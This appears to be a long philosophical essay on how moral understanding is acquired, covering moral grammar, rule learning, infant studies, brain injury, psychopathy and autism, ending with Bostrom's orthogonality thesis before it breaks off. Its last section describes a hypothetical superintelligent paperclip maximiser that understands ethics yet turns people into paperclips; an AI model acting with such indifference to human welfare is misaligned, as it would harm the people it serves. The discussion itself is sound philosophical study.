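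Mikhail argues that experience gives children too little information to learn all this. Parents say "don't hit" and "say sorry", but they rarely mention means and side effects. Children can't see the distinction in behaviour either, since the same arm movement can cause harm as a means in one situation and as a side effect in another. A child would have to pick out the right hidden features of acts from countless others that fit her experience equally well. Mikhail concludes that she must have an innate disposition to acquire the relevant concepts and principles. Mahlmann's *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (2023) defends a similar account, which also covers justice, duties to care for others and respect for human beings.

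The trolley data only partly support this. Approval fell by about 73 percentage points between the lever and footbridge cases, but by only 16 points between the two loop cases, where the main difference is whether the man's death is a means. Most of the larger gap must have another explanation, such as physical contact. Young children seem to respond to contact too. Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues found in 2010 that children aged three to five were more willing to approve of harming one person to save five if nobody had to touch the victim.

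### Learning a rule from three examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people can infer subtle moral rules with the kind of statistical reasoning that children use to learn words. Suppose someone points to three dalmatians and calls each one a "fep". The word could mean "dalmatian" or "dog", but if it meant "dog", it would be an odd coincidence that all three were dalmatians. This illustrates the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit the examples, each example favours the narrowest, and its advantage grows as examples accumulate.

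A girl starts at a nursery where the staff scold children about toys on the stairs. The rule might prohibit only putting toys there, or it might also prohibit walking past a toy that someone else has left. Suppose that in an ordinary month children put a toy on the stairs 10 times and walk past one 20 times. They would break the narrow rule 10 times and the wide rule 30 times. If each scolding is equally likely to be for any of these violations, the probability that it is for a particular case of putting a toy on the stairs is 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/30 under the wide one.

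After three scoldings, all for putting toys on the stairs, the ratio is (1/10)³ to (1/30)³, or 27 to 1. If the girl first thought the two rules equally likely, she should be about 96 per cent sure of the narrow one. Even if she first thought the wide rule three times as likely, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the narrow one.

The calculation depends on how the examples she sees are selected. If the staff can't tell who has walked past a toy, they will scold only the children who put toys there, whichever rule the staff are enforcing. Three scoldings would then give her no evidence about which rule it is.

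Nichols and colleagues gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asked whether other people had broken it. If everyone in the examples had brought about the forbidden outcome, participants tended to infer that letting it happen was allowed. If some of the examples showed people letting it happen, participants tended to infer that the rule also forbade that. The researchers also searched transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all the reprimands were for something a child had done, rather than something the child had allowed to happen.

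In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred the narrow rule after a single example of someone causing the outcome on purpose. This result is stronger than the size principle alone would predict. In the nursery example, one scolding shifts the odds towards the narrow rule by a factor of only three, which would leave a girl who had favoured the wide rule undecided. People therefore seem to expect narrow rules before they have much evidence, as they would if the bias were innate.

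Ayars and Nichols think people could have learned this bias from other rules. Someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains a single colour will need to see only one marble from a new bag to guess the colour of the rest. She has formed an overhypothesis, a belief about what bags are generally like. Similarly, a child who learns mostly rules about what people do, rather than what they allow, will expect the next rule to be about what people do.

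To test this, Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three rules against causing an outcome and others three rules against allowing an outcome. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, people who had learned three such rules expected this more strongly than people who had learned one. In a third study, some people read about laws that punish accidents and others read about laws that punish only deliberate acts. Those who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

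The experiments show that experience can change what people expect of rules, but they don't show that the original bias came from experience. The participants were adults who had been learning rules all their lives, and an innate bias could also change with experience.

Mikhail is interested in the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. This is not quite the difference between causing and allowing, because pulling the lever and pushing the man both cause a death. The size principle could lead children to a rule against harm as a means if adults scolded them only for that kind of harm. But adults also scold a boy for trampling a flowerbed to reach his ball, even though the damage is a side effect. A child has to learn that a good enough reason can excuse a harmful side effect but seldom excuses harming someone as a means. She sees some examples of this, as when her parents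 thank a nurse who hurts her with a needle to protect her from measles, but tell off her brother for pinching her to make the baby laugh. It is an open question whether children meet enough pairs like this and learn from them.

Defenders of moral grammar reply that they never called such learning impossible, only unlikely given what children experience. They add that, besides a few prohibitions, children learn excuses, such as self-defence and duress, and rules against taking unreasonable risks. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends his account to some of what children learn beyond prohibitions, including a principle of liberty, under which people may do whatever the rules do not prohibit. Gerald Gaus and Nichols reported in 2017 that adults who had learned a set of prohibitions tended to infer this principle, while adults who had learned a set of permissions tended to infer that everything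 else was prohibited. If children learn in the same way, whether they think they may do things no rule mentions may depend on whether their parents mostly teach them prohibitions or permissions.

### Railton's map of the social world

Nichols describes children learning from other people's reactions to particular acts. Peter Railton (2017) argues in *Moral Learning* that children can also learn to recognise harm and unfairness without an innate moral faculty or instruction in the local rules, much as they learn their way around a house.

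Railton thinks infants build a map of the people around them, much as a rat builds a map of a maze it has explored. The rat's map doesn't depend on where the rat is standing, and while the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze and constructs short cuts it has never taken. Infants depend on adults for almost everything, so they need to predict what adults will do, and how an adult treats other people is good evidence. A child who is an adult's favourite should still take note of the favouritism, because the favourite may be someone else tomorrow.

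Railton also argues against relying on innate rules. A rule against harm is no use to an infant who can't tell what hurts people or whether a blow was an accident. She has to learn these things from experience, and by the time she has learned them, she is already sorting acts the way the innate rule was supposed to explain.

Railton counts this learning as moral only if it meets conditions that he thinks most moral theories share. It must be impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority. It must also guide thought and action, and give weight to the harms and benefits to everyone affected. Prediction can help a child meet some of these conditions, but it can't make her care about those harms, since swindlers predict people well without caring about the harm they do.

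Railton accepts that he needs evidence that children care about other people's pain for its own sake, and he cites studies in which infants of 12 to 16 months try to work out why someone is upset and help without reward. He also reports that when adults imagine someone else's pain, their brains respond mainly to how unpleasant it is and less to its sensory details. These findings are good evidence that people have such concern, but weaker evidence that they acquire it through general learning. A learner that had never felt anything unpleasant could predict what people in pain will do but could not imagine how unpleasant their pain is.

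Some children reject local moral rules, which suggests that they do more than absorb them. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say hitting would be wrong even if the adult in charge allowed it, but they don't say this about breaking a dress code. From about six, a few children in meat-eating families become vegetarians, and they mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. If eating meat is wrong, these children may have discovered a moral truth that their parents missed, although they could have heard the idea from someone else.

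### What trolley judgements are about

Railton also polled his ethics students informally and anonymously about the trolley cases, adding three of his own. In Beckon, you save five people by beckoning to a large man, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. In Wave, you wave the five to safety, but another worker sees you and steps in front of the trolley. In Bus, you push a large man onto a suicide bomber, which kills them both but saves five passengers. Railton asked students whether you should do each of these things, and whether they would trust a friend less for having done it.

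| Case | Victim used as a means? | Direct force? | Students who said you should | Students who would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | no | no | 85% | 18% |
| Loop | yes | no | 90% | not reported |
| Footbridge | yes | yes | 41% | 78% |
| Beckon | yes | no | 42% | 79% |
| Wave | no | no | 87% | 13% |
| Bus | yes | yes | 70% | 20% |

Mikhail's distinction doesn't fit these answers very well, because large majorities approved of using the man in Loop and in Bus. Force doesn't fit them either, since Beckon involves no force and most students rejected it. Trust fits better. Railton suggests that students imagine what sort of person could bring himself to do the act, and that their unease is about his character. The polls usually had only 30 to 45 respondents, who saw one another's results, and Railton says they fall far short of a proper experiment. But if he is right,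 the child may have learned whom to be wary of rather than a principle about means and side effects, and the principle may only roughly summarise her reactions.

Joshua Greene is less optimistic about intuitions that people learn this way. In *The Rat-a-gorical Imperative* (2017), a reply to an earlier statement of Railton's view, he argues that learning produces good moral intuitions only if people have representative experience and their training rewards the right values, but neither condition holds reliably.

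Experience misleads people about unusual cases. Railton gives the example of a man who goes down to his cellar to replace a dead light bulb and flips the switch on the way, because that has always turned on the light. Cushman suggests that pushing someone feels wrong for a similar reason. Violent shoving nearly always does more harm than good, so people acquire a strong aversion to it, which persists even in the rare case where a shove would save five lives. Greene says such intuitions are right, but about a different question from the one people face.

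Railton's results partly support this. In the class he describes, 41 per cent of students said you should push the man, yet none would trust a friend more for doing it. Whether a person is trustworthy is therefore a different question from whether his act is right, and the students' unease is mainly about his trustworthiness. Railton doesn't claim that this unease settles whether the act is right. In one of his classes, 56 per cent favoured pushing by the end of term.

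Greene's other condition matters more for moral discovery. Suppose two villages claim the same river, and each praises its children for defending its claim. The children in both villages learn well, and the more they learn, the more firmly the two groups disagree. Railton acknowledges that everyone learns from a skewed sample, because everyone grows up in a particular family and place. He thinks wider experience can correct the bias, and cites the rapid fall in prejudice against gay people once many of them were open about their lives.

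One of his polls shows this kind of correction on a small scale. In it, 38 per cent of students wanted self-driving cars to swerve into a wall, killing the rider, to save five pedestrians. At the next class, he asked whose point of view they had imagined, and 66 per cent said the rider's. When he repeated the original question, support for swerving rose to 57 per cent, and a week later it was 63 per cent.

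The students presumably already believed that a pedestrian's life matters as much as a rider's, and considering the other point of view helped them apply that belief. It is harder to see how experience could correct someone like Ben, who gave the stranger's pain no weight. A child who thinks the stove is cold learns otherwise when she touches it, but she won't learn from outsiders' resentment that she is wrong to discount them unless she already thinks their complaints count.

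### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had little time to learn about morality, so their reactions might show which parts of it are innate. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2014) argues that humans have an innate moral core that stays largely intact throughout life and limits how experience can shape their moral development.

The best-known evidence comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and didn't move by itself, which suggests that they weren't just attracted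 to upward pushing. Scientific American's *Origins of morality puppet show style* quotes the researchers' claim that these evaluations resemble genuine moral judgements because "they do not stem from infants' own experiences with the actors involved".

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point steadily up the hill, so infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* describes this dispute.

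ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analysed the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was the choice of 49.34 per cent of those who saw the climber, and 55.85 per cent of those who saw an inanimate object on the hill preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. Since the climber condition included roughly 300 infants, the true share who prefer the helper in this version of the experiment is unlikely to be much above 55 per cent, compared with the 93 per cent found in the original study.

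Infants might still prefer helpers in other experiments, or develop the preference later. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined many studies with different procedures and found that roughly two-thirds of infants chose the more helpful character. But small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so the ManyBabies result is a good reason to expect the true figure to be lower. The ManyBabies result weakens the case for an innate moral core. It also weakens Railton's case for early learning, since he relied on the same line of research when he wrote that infants prefer helpers "with high reliability".

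Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that infants think helping is right. As Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom note, any social animal benefits from knowing which companions are likely to help it. A six-month-old who reaches for the helper may just be choosing a useful companion.

### Learning a rule and learning that it is right

Nichols's rational learner can become very confident about what a community's rules are without learning whether they are correct. Imagine a girl in sixteenth-century London who hears adults scold boys for hurting their sisters, neighbours and servants, but never for hurting a bear. The rule might protect only people, or it might protect every creature that can suffer. By the size principle, each scolding makes the narrower rule more likely, and before long she can be almost certain, and right, that the rule doesn't protect bears. But if bear-baiting is wrong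 and she takes the rule to be the truth about morality, good reasoning has led her to share her community's mistake.

People seem inclined to treat consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true, as they did in several experiments reported by Ayars and Nichols in *Rational learners and metaethics*. But the girl's neighbours learned about bears the same way she is learning now, so their agreement is not independent and adds little evidence.

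To find the mistake, she would have to consider the possibility that a bear's suffering matters even though nobody is scolded for causing it. A rational learner can only choose among the hypotheses it considers, and if it gives one of them a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability. Some of the concepts she needs come with general intelligence, since any planner has to distinguish means from side effects. A burglar, for example, opens a window to get into the house and knows that the noise may wake the dog. So children may not need an innate moral grammar to notice this distinction. But the burglar can't learn from planning that it matters morally whether he harms someone as a means or as a side effect, or that harm to anyone else matters at all.

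A learner also needs a reason to pay attention to others. Children pay attention because they depend on adults, dislike being scolded, and get upset when someone cries. Railton accepts that infants could hardly learn from adults without trusting them to some extent from the start. A general learner with none of these dispositions might watch a nursery for years, out of curiosity or because someone had told it to, and learn to predict every scolding, but it would have no reason to ask whether the children deserved to be scolded.

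## Brain injury, psychopathy and autism

Some people lose part of their emotional life or never have it, though no child grows up with ordinary intelligence and no feelings at all. They include people with injuries to one region of the brain and people with psychopathy. Philosophers have also cited autistic people, more controversially. Hume thought people know right from wrong by feeling, which implies that someone with less of the relevant feeling should judge worse. That person should judge about as well as anyone else if moral knowledge comes from reason, as Kant thought.

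### Injury in adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe a patient known as EVR, whose surgery for a brain tumour at 35 damaged this region on both sides. He had been prudent and responsible, but afterwards he became too unreliable to keep a job, went bankrupt in a foolish business venture, saw his marriage end and moved in with his parents. Yet his scores on nearly all the standard tests of intelligence, language and attention were normal or better.

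In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested EVR's social knowledge. He could suggest ways of settling a quarrel and predict the result of each. He scored between Stages 4 and 5 on Kohlberg's interview, a good result for an adult. Damasio later wrote that EVR listed many things a person might do in one situation, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. EVR seems to have still understood morality even though he could no longer run his life.

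In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had suffered this injury as adults. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A psychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from their families. Five had severe impairments in all three, and the sixth had milder ones. Disturbing pictures did not produce the normal changes in their skin conductance, a measure of sweating.

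The six patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?". The patients gave similar answers to the others on moral scenarios that arouse little emotion, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. Like everyone else, all six also rejected the terrible acts in eight scenarios where little justified them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it.

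The patients differed from the healthy group on 13 scenarios in which a terrible act has a strong justification, such as smothering a baby to save several people. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times as high. If healthy people said yes half the time, the patients would say yes about 82 per cent of the time.

Koenigs and colleagues conclude that normal judgements about such cases require emotion, but normal judgements may not be correct. Many utilitarians would say that the patients gave the right answers and that horror misled the healthy people. So the experiment doesn't show that losing these emotions makes anyone worse at discovering what is right. The eight easy scenarios are more informative, because they show that people with very little empathy or guilt can still reject cruelty and neglect.

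Other experiments have found judgments that look more like mistakes. In *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010), nine people injured as adults judged attempted harm more leniently than comparison groups did. Few people would excuse a man who tried to poison his wife's coffee just because the powder he used turned out to be sugar. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, concludes that such patients judge mostly by outcomes and neglect intentions. Adults with this injury therefore keep much, but not all, of their moral understanding.

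Blunted emotion may not fully explain their answers either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People with this injury reject unfair offers more often than others do, even though it costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that here they seem to react too strongly, so a simple loss of emotion can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the injury reduces compassion and guilt but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. If so, these patients are far from emotionless reasoners.

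### Injury in childhood

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered brain injuries before they were 16 months old. A vehicle ran over one at 15 months, and she seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other had an operation for a brain tumour at three months. He grew up to steal, threaten people and neglect his child. Neither showed guilt. Both had stable homes and attentive parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

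Both scored between the 25th and 75th percentiles on the reported parts of an intelligence test. But when they discussed Heinz's dilemma, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They also thought of few ways to resolve disputes. EVR, who developed normally for 35 years before his operation, could do both tasks well.

The difference suggests that people need certain emotions to acquire moral understanding but can keep most of it if they later lose those emotions. Hearing plays a similar role in speech. Someone who goes deaf at 40 can still talk, but a child born deaf won't pick up spoken language in the usual way.

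The two patients may also have lacked something more general than moral emotion. They did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on a gambling game with four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid only $50 a card but cost $250 for every ten, a net gain of $250. Unlike healthy people, the patients didn't learn to prefer the decks with smaller prizes.

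Adults with frontal injuries also keep choosing the bad decks, but most of them learned right from wrong before they were hurt. So a child may need the ability to learn from losses and punishment in order to learn morality. That ability also helps people learn about hot stoves and bad investments, so it looks more like part of general intelligence than a moral sense. On this explanation, the early injury damaged a general way of learning without lowering IQ scores.

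Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied a larger group using 50 scenarios like those in the 2007 experiment. Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, gives the numbers: eight people with early injuries to the region, nine with early injuries elsewhere, and, from the earlier experiment, the six patients with adult injuries and the 12 healthy people. The two groups with ventromedial injuries compared with the others as follows:

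| Kind of scenario | Example | Adult injury | Early injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish act against a moral rule | Harming an annoying boss | Normal: rarely said yes | Said yes more often than every other group |
| Minor wrong that helps others | Lying to save people from physical harm | Normal | Normal |
| Terrible act that saves more people | Smothering a crying baby to save a group | Said yes more often | Said yes more often |

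People with early injuries apparently gave some weight to others' welfare, since they would usually lie to protect someone, but they gave it less weight when it conflicted with their own interests. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that those injured before age five accepted selfish acts most often, followed by those injured at school age. We would expect this pattern if moral learning takes years and the injury interrupts it.

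The samples are too small to show that the emotions are necessary. Suppose all eight people with early injuries had made selfish judgements. If 31 per cent of all children with such injuries grew up to judge normally, a random sample of eight would still include none of them about one time in 20. A random sample of two would miss them equally often if 78 per cent grew up to judge normally. The samples also weren't random, because doctors are more likely to hear about a child with an old head injury who steals than about one who becomes a kind and reliable adult. A single exception would show that a person can acquire moral understanding in some other way.

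Another weakness is that most of the evidence from the larger group concerns what people say they would do. Someone who says he would lie on his CV may be admitting that he is dishonest rather than claiming that lying is right. However, one patient did say that it would be fine to lie on a CV, which is a moral judgement, and the interviews from 1999 included direct questions about right and wrong.

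An early injury also affects more than emotion. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses the possibility that distant parts of the brain need signals from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally, so that damage in infancy would change many areas. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* cites a study of 240 patients with various brain injuries, in which patients injured earlier had lower IQs, though still in the average range.

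Experiments on learning in adults avoid some of these problems. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, by Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, compared 28 adults who had damage to this region with 21 who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. Participants learned by trial and error which choices won rewards for themselves and which did so for another person. Damage to the region disrupted learning to reward the other person. An adult with this injury might remember that kindness is good but be slow to learn what would be kind to someone new. That fits the distinction between acquiring and keeping moral knowledge, although learning which choice rewards someone else is much simpler than learning that one ought to help.

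### What psychopaths know

People with psychopathy are typically callous, deceitful and impulsive, and feel little guilt. A physician in the 1830s called the condition "moral insanity". Some philosophers and lawyers still think psychopaths lack the moral knowledge a person needs to be responsible for a crime.

The psychologist James Blair tested this idea in 1995 with the moral/conventional task, which checks whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions, as young children do. He asked patients in British secure hospitals whether moral violations, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class, would be acceptable if no rule prohibited them. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in his small sample tended to say that every act would still be wrong, even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair concluded that they couldn't tell the two kinds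 of rule apart, because they had never learned to associate certain acts with a victim's distress.

But Blair had expected the opposite mistake. If psychopaths don't feel why hitting is wrong, they should treat the ban on hitting as a rule that a teacher can suspend. Blair suggested that the patients wanted to convince staff that they had reformed. Patients who hope to be released have a good reason to condemn everything, and if that is why these patients did so, their answers show little about what they understand.

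In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this temptation by telling 109 prisoners how many of the acts to sort into each category. A prisoner could no longer make a good impression by calling everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, though some components of psychopathy were related to performance. IQ was too, as one would expect if the task partly tests general ability. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

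Research on moral dilemmas has been similarly inconsistent. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people gave similar answers. Cima's group argued that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Other researchers found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. On Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test, psychopaths did worse than others in one study, about the same in two, and better in a fourth.

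Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and at 0.10 with weaker moral reasoning. These correlations are small. If we chose two people at random, the more psychopathic one would give the more unusual answers only about 55 per cent of the time, and show the weaker moral reasoning about 53 per cent of the time. As with the brain injuries, the unusual answers were usually utilitarian, which doesn't necessarily make them mistaken.

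Averages can hide larger differences. *Rational, emotional, or both? Subcomponents of psychopathy predict opposing moral decisions* describes effects that would partly cancel out in a total score. In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues found preliminary evidence that psychopaths consider different things relevant to morality. In some of the studies they analyzed, psychopaths cared less than others about harm and fairness but about as much about loyalty and purity. If suffering matters morally, a person who finds it less relevant has missed something, even if he can sort rules correctly.

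The difference in conduct is larger and less controversial, since psychopaths commit more crimes. Part of this link is true by definition, because the standard psychopathy checklist counts a criminal record and childhood antisocial behaviour towards the score. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* avoids this problem by asking 102 students two questions about each dilemma. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. Few students are psychopaths, but the result suggests that psychopathic traits affect what people are willing to do more than what they judge to be right.

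A psychopath could also give the right answers without believing them, by reporting what other people call wrong. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. Psychopathy seemed to involve differences in both kinds of judgment. So some people with psychopathic traits may know society's standards less well, while others may know them but reject them.

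Even when psychopaths judge sincerely, they may reach their judgements differently. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* cites brain-imaging studies in which people with few psychopathic traits engaged emotional processes centred on the amygdala during moral tasks, while people with many appeared to rely more on frontal areas involved in abstract reasoning. The paper also warns that ordinary dilemmas may miss a real deficit, because someone can reject pushing a man off a bridge just by knowing the rule against killing, without considering how frightened the man would be.

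These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that children need normal emotions to acquire moral understanding. Psychopathy usually begins early in life, so if a lack of empathy and guilt prevented moral learning, adult psychopaths should reason as badly as the two patients from 1999, but on average they reason nearly as well as other people. Taber-Thomas and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and found that psychopathic prisoners accepted selfish acts more often than other prisoners, but those questions also asked what the prisoners would do. The two patients might have had a wider problem with learning than most psychopaths have, or psychopaths might feel enough emotion as children to acquire moral understanding.

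### Autism and Kennett's argument

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and interact, and autistic people often have intense interests and a strong preference for routine. It has no special connection with cruelty. Philosophers became interested in it because psychologists used to describe it as a disorder of empathy.

Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that if a lack of empathy explained why psychopaths disregard morality, autistic people should disregard it too. But many don't, and some become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents", as she wrote in a passage quoted in the blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010). She thinks they do this through explicit reasoning and a concern to do what they have reason to do, which supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

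An autistic woman might not notice from a colleague's face that her joke about funerals has hurt him. But she may remember that his father has just died, work out that the joke was probably painful, and apologise because she thinks it wrong to hurt people carelessly. She has reached the same conclusion as a more intuitive person, but later and by inference.

Much of Kennett's evidence comes from what articulate autistic adults have written about themselves. They can describe their own reasoning well, but they don't represent all autistic people, and people in general explain their motives imperfectly. There is some experimental support. Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional task in 1996 and found that they could distinguish the two kinds of rule, even if they failed tests of understanding what other people believe. In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues found that autistic adults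 gave less weight than others to innocent intentions when judging accidental harm. This suggests difficulty with part of moral judgement rather than a lack of moral concern.

The argument's weakest premise is that autistic people lack empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Autistic people seem to differ from others mainly in cognitive empathy, and psychopaths mainly in affective empathy. The philosopher Michael Slote objected that an autistic person may miss social cues and still feel for others. Blair's result doesn't help Kennett here, since Blair thought autistic children learn to tell moral rules from conventional ones partly because other people's distress affects them. If the woman who made the joke feels terrible once she realises what she has done, Hume's theory could explain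 her apology as easily as Kant's.

Some of the apparent empathy deficit in autistic people may have other causes. Perhaps half of them have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions. Many non-autistic people have it too, and some studies suggest that it explains lower scores on empathy tests better than autism does. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that misunderstanding runs both ways, because non-autistic people are also bad at telling what autistic people feel. Researchers who test autistic people's empathy only by asking them to read non-autistic faces will miss that the misunderstanding is mutual.

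Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) calls the evidence for an empathy deficit shaky and rooted in prejudice against disabled people. It criticises the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum for concluding that autistic people have no moral capacity, and Nathan Stout for the milder claim that they struggle with the finer features of moral judgement. Barnbaum's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the conscientious autistic people Kennett's argument relies on.

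Victoria McGeer accepts that explicit rules are important to many autistic people but denies that this makes them pure reasoners. She suggests that their moral concern can grow out of a strong feeling for order. For example, a boy might get upset when anyone jumps a queue, even if he loses nothing by it. He cares about the rule, and that caring is an emotion. If she is right, Kennett has found a different emotional route to morality rather than an unemotional one.

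Kennett's argument still supports the more limited conclusion that good moral judgement doesn't require quick social intuition. People who find it hard to read others can use general intelligence to learn what hurts other people, by asking, remembering and inferring. Evidence about autistic people can't settle whether general intelligence can also supply concern for others, since autistic people have feelings that could be the source of their concern.

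### Reasoners with a different design

None of these studies tests whether anyone discovers moral truth. The researchers compared patients' answers with those of healthy people or with Kohlberg's stages, so a patient who saw that everyone else was wrong about a moral question would have looked impaired.

The patients also had feelings that an artificial reasoner could lack. EVR had felt pain and affection for 35 years before his operation, and the two people whose brains were injured in infancy could still be hurt, frightened or pleased. A psychopath is a natural model for an AI that understands ethics and ignores it, but he too knows from experience what suffering is like, and he grew up among people who told him what was cruel. His judgement that burning someone is wrong may depend on both that experience and that teaching, and no experiment on psychopaths has removed either.

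Finally, the traits that human brains rely on for morality may not be essential to it. If children learn about right and wrong through guilt and fear of punishment, a child without those emotions may be badly handicapped, while a machine designed to learn from arguments might not need them. But psychopaths and people with brain injuries also keep many human dispositions that no researcher thought to test, such as an interest in other people's faces. A machine without those dispositions could fail to understand something that all of these people understood.

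## The superintelligence that understands ethics and ignores it

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more capable than any person, whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It lacks even the experience of suffering and the moral upbringing that psychopaths have. It bears people no ill will, but it can turn their cities, and eventually their bodies, into paperclips.

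The example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motivations. Suppose the machine has read all of moral philosophy, finds mistakes that no philosopher has noticed, and gives excellent moral advice to anyone who asks, but then turns the people it advised into paperclips. If such a machine is possible, a reasoner can understand morality and discover what is right without caring about it.

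### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent with this skill can work out how to get what it wants, whatever that is. Many people use the word more broadly, and the narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend. Bostrom says that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational but could still plan perfectly.

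The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom mentions that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds that no agent could function well if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

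Armstrong's best argument is that anyone who denies even this must claim that, for some goal, no efficient system pursuing it could exist. A society with huge resources and every incentive would have to fail to build one, even after a million years of trying, and would also have to be unable to achieve the goal itself. These claims are hard to believe about paperclips. However, a society that made paperclips because someone threatened it would want them only as a means to safety. The example shows that intelligent agents can pursue a pointless goal very well, but it is weaker evidence that they could want nothing else.

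Neither philosopher claims that such a machine is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then write as though they had shown it to be probable.

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis would be supported by Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, but he doesn't think the thesis depends on that theory. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

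Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully comprehends them is motivated to act on them. An agent might plan perfectly but lack some faculty that it needs to comprehend those facts. But then the agent can't be a machine that understands morality better than every human moral philosopher. If it makes paperclips because it can't fully grasp morality, it is an example of general intelligence failing to discover moral truth.

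### Could it question its goal?

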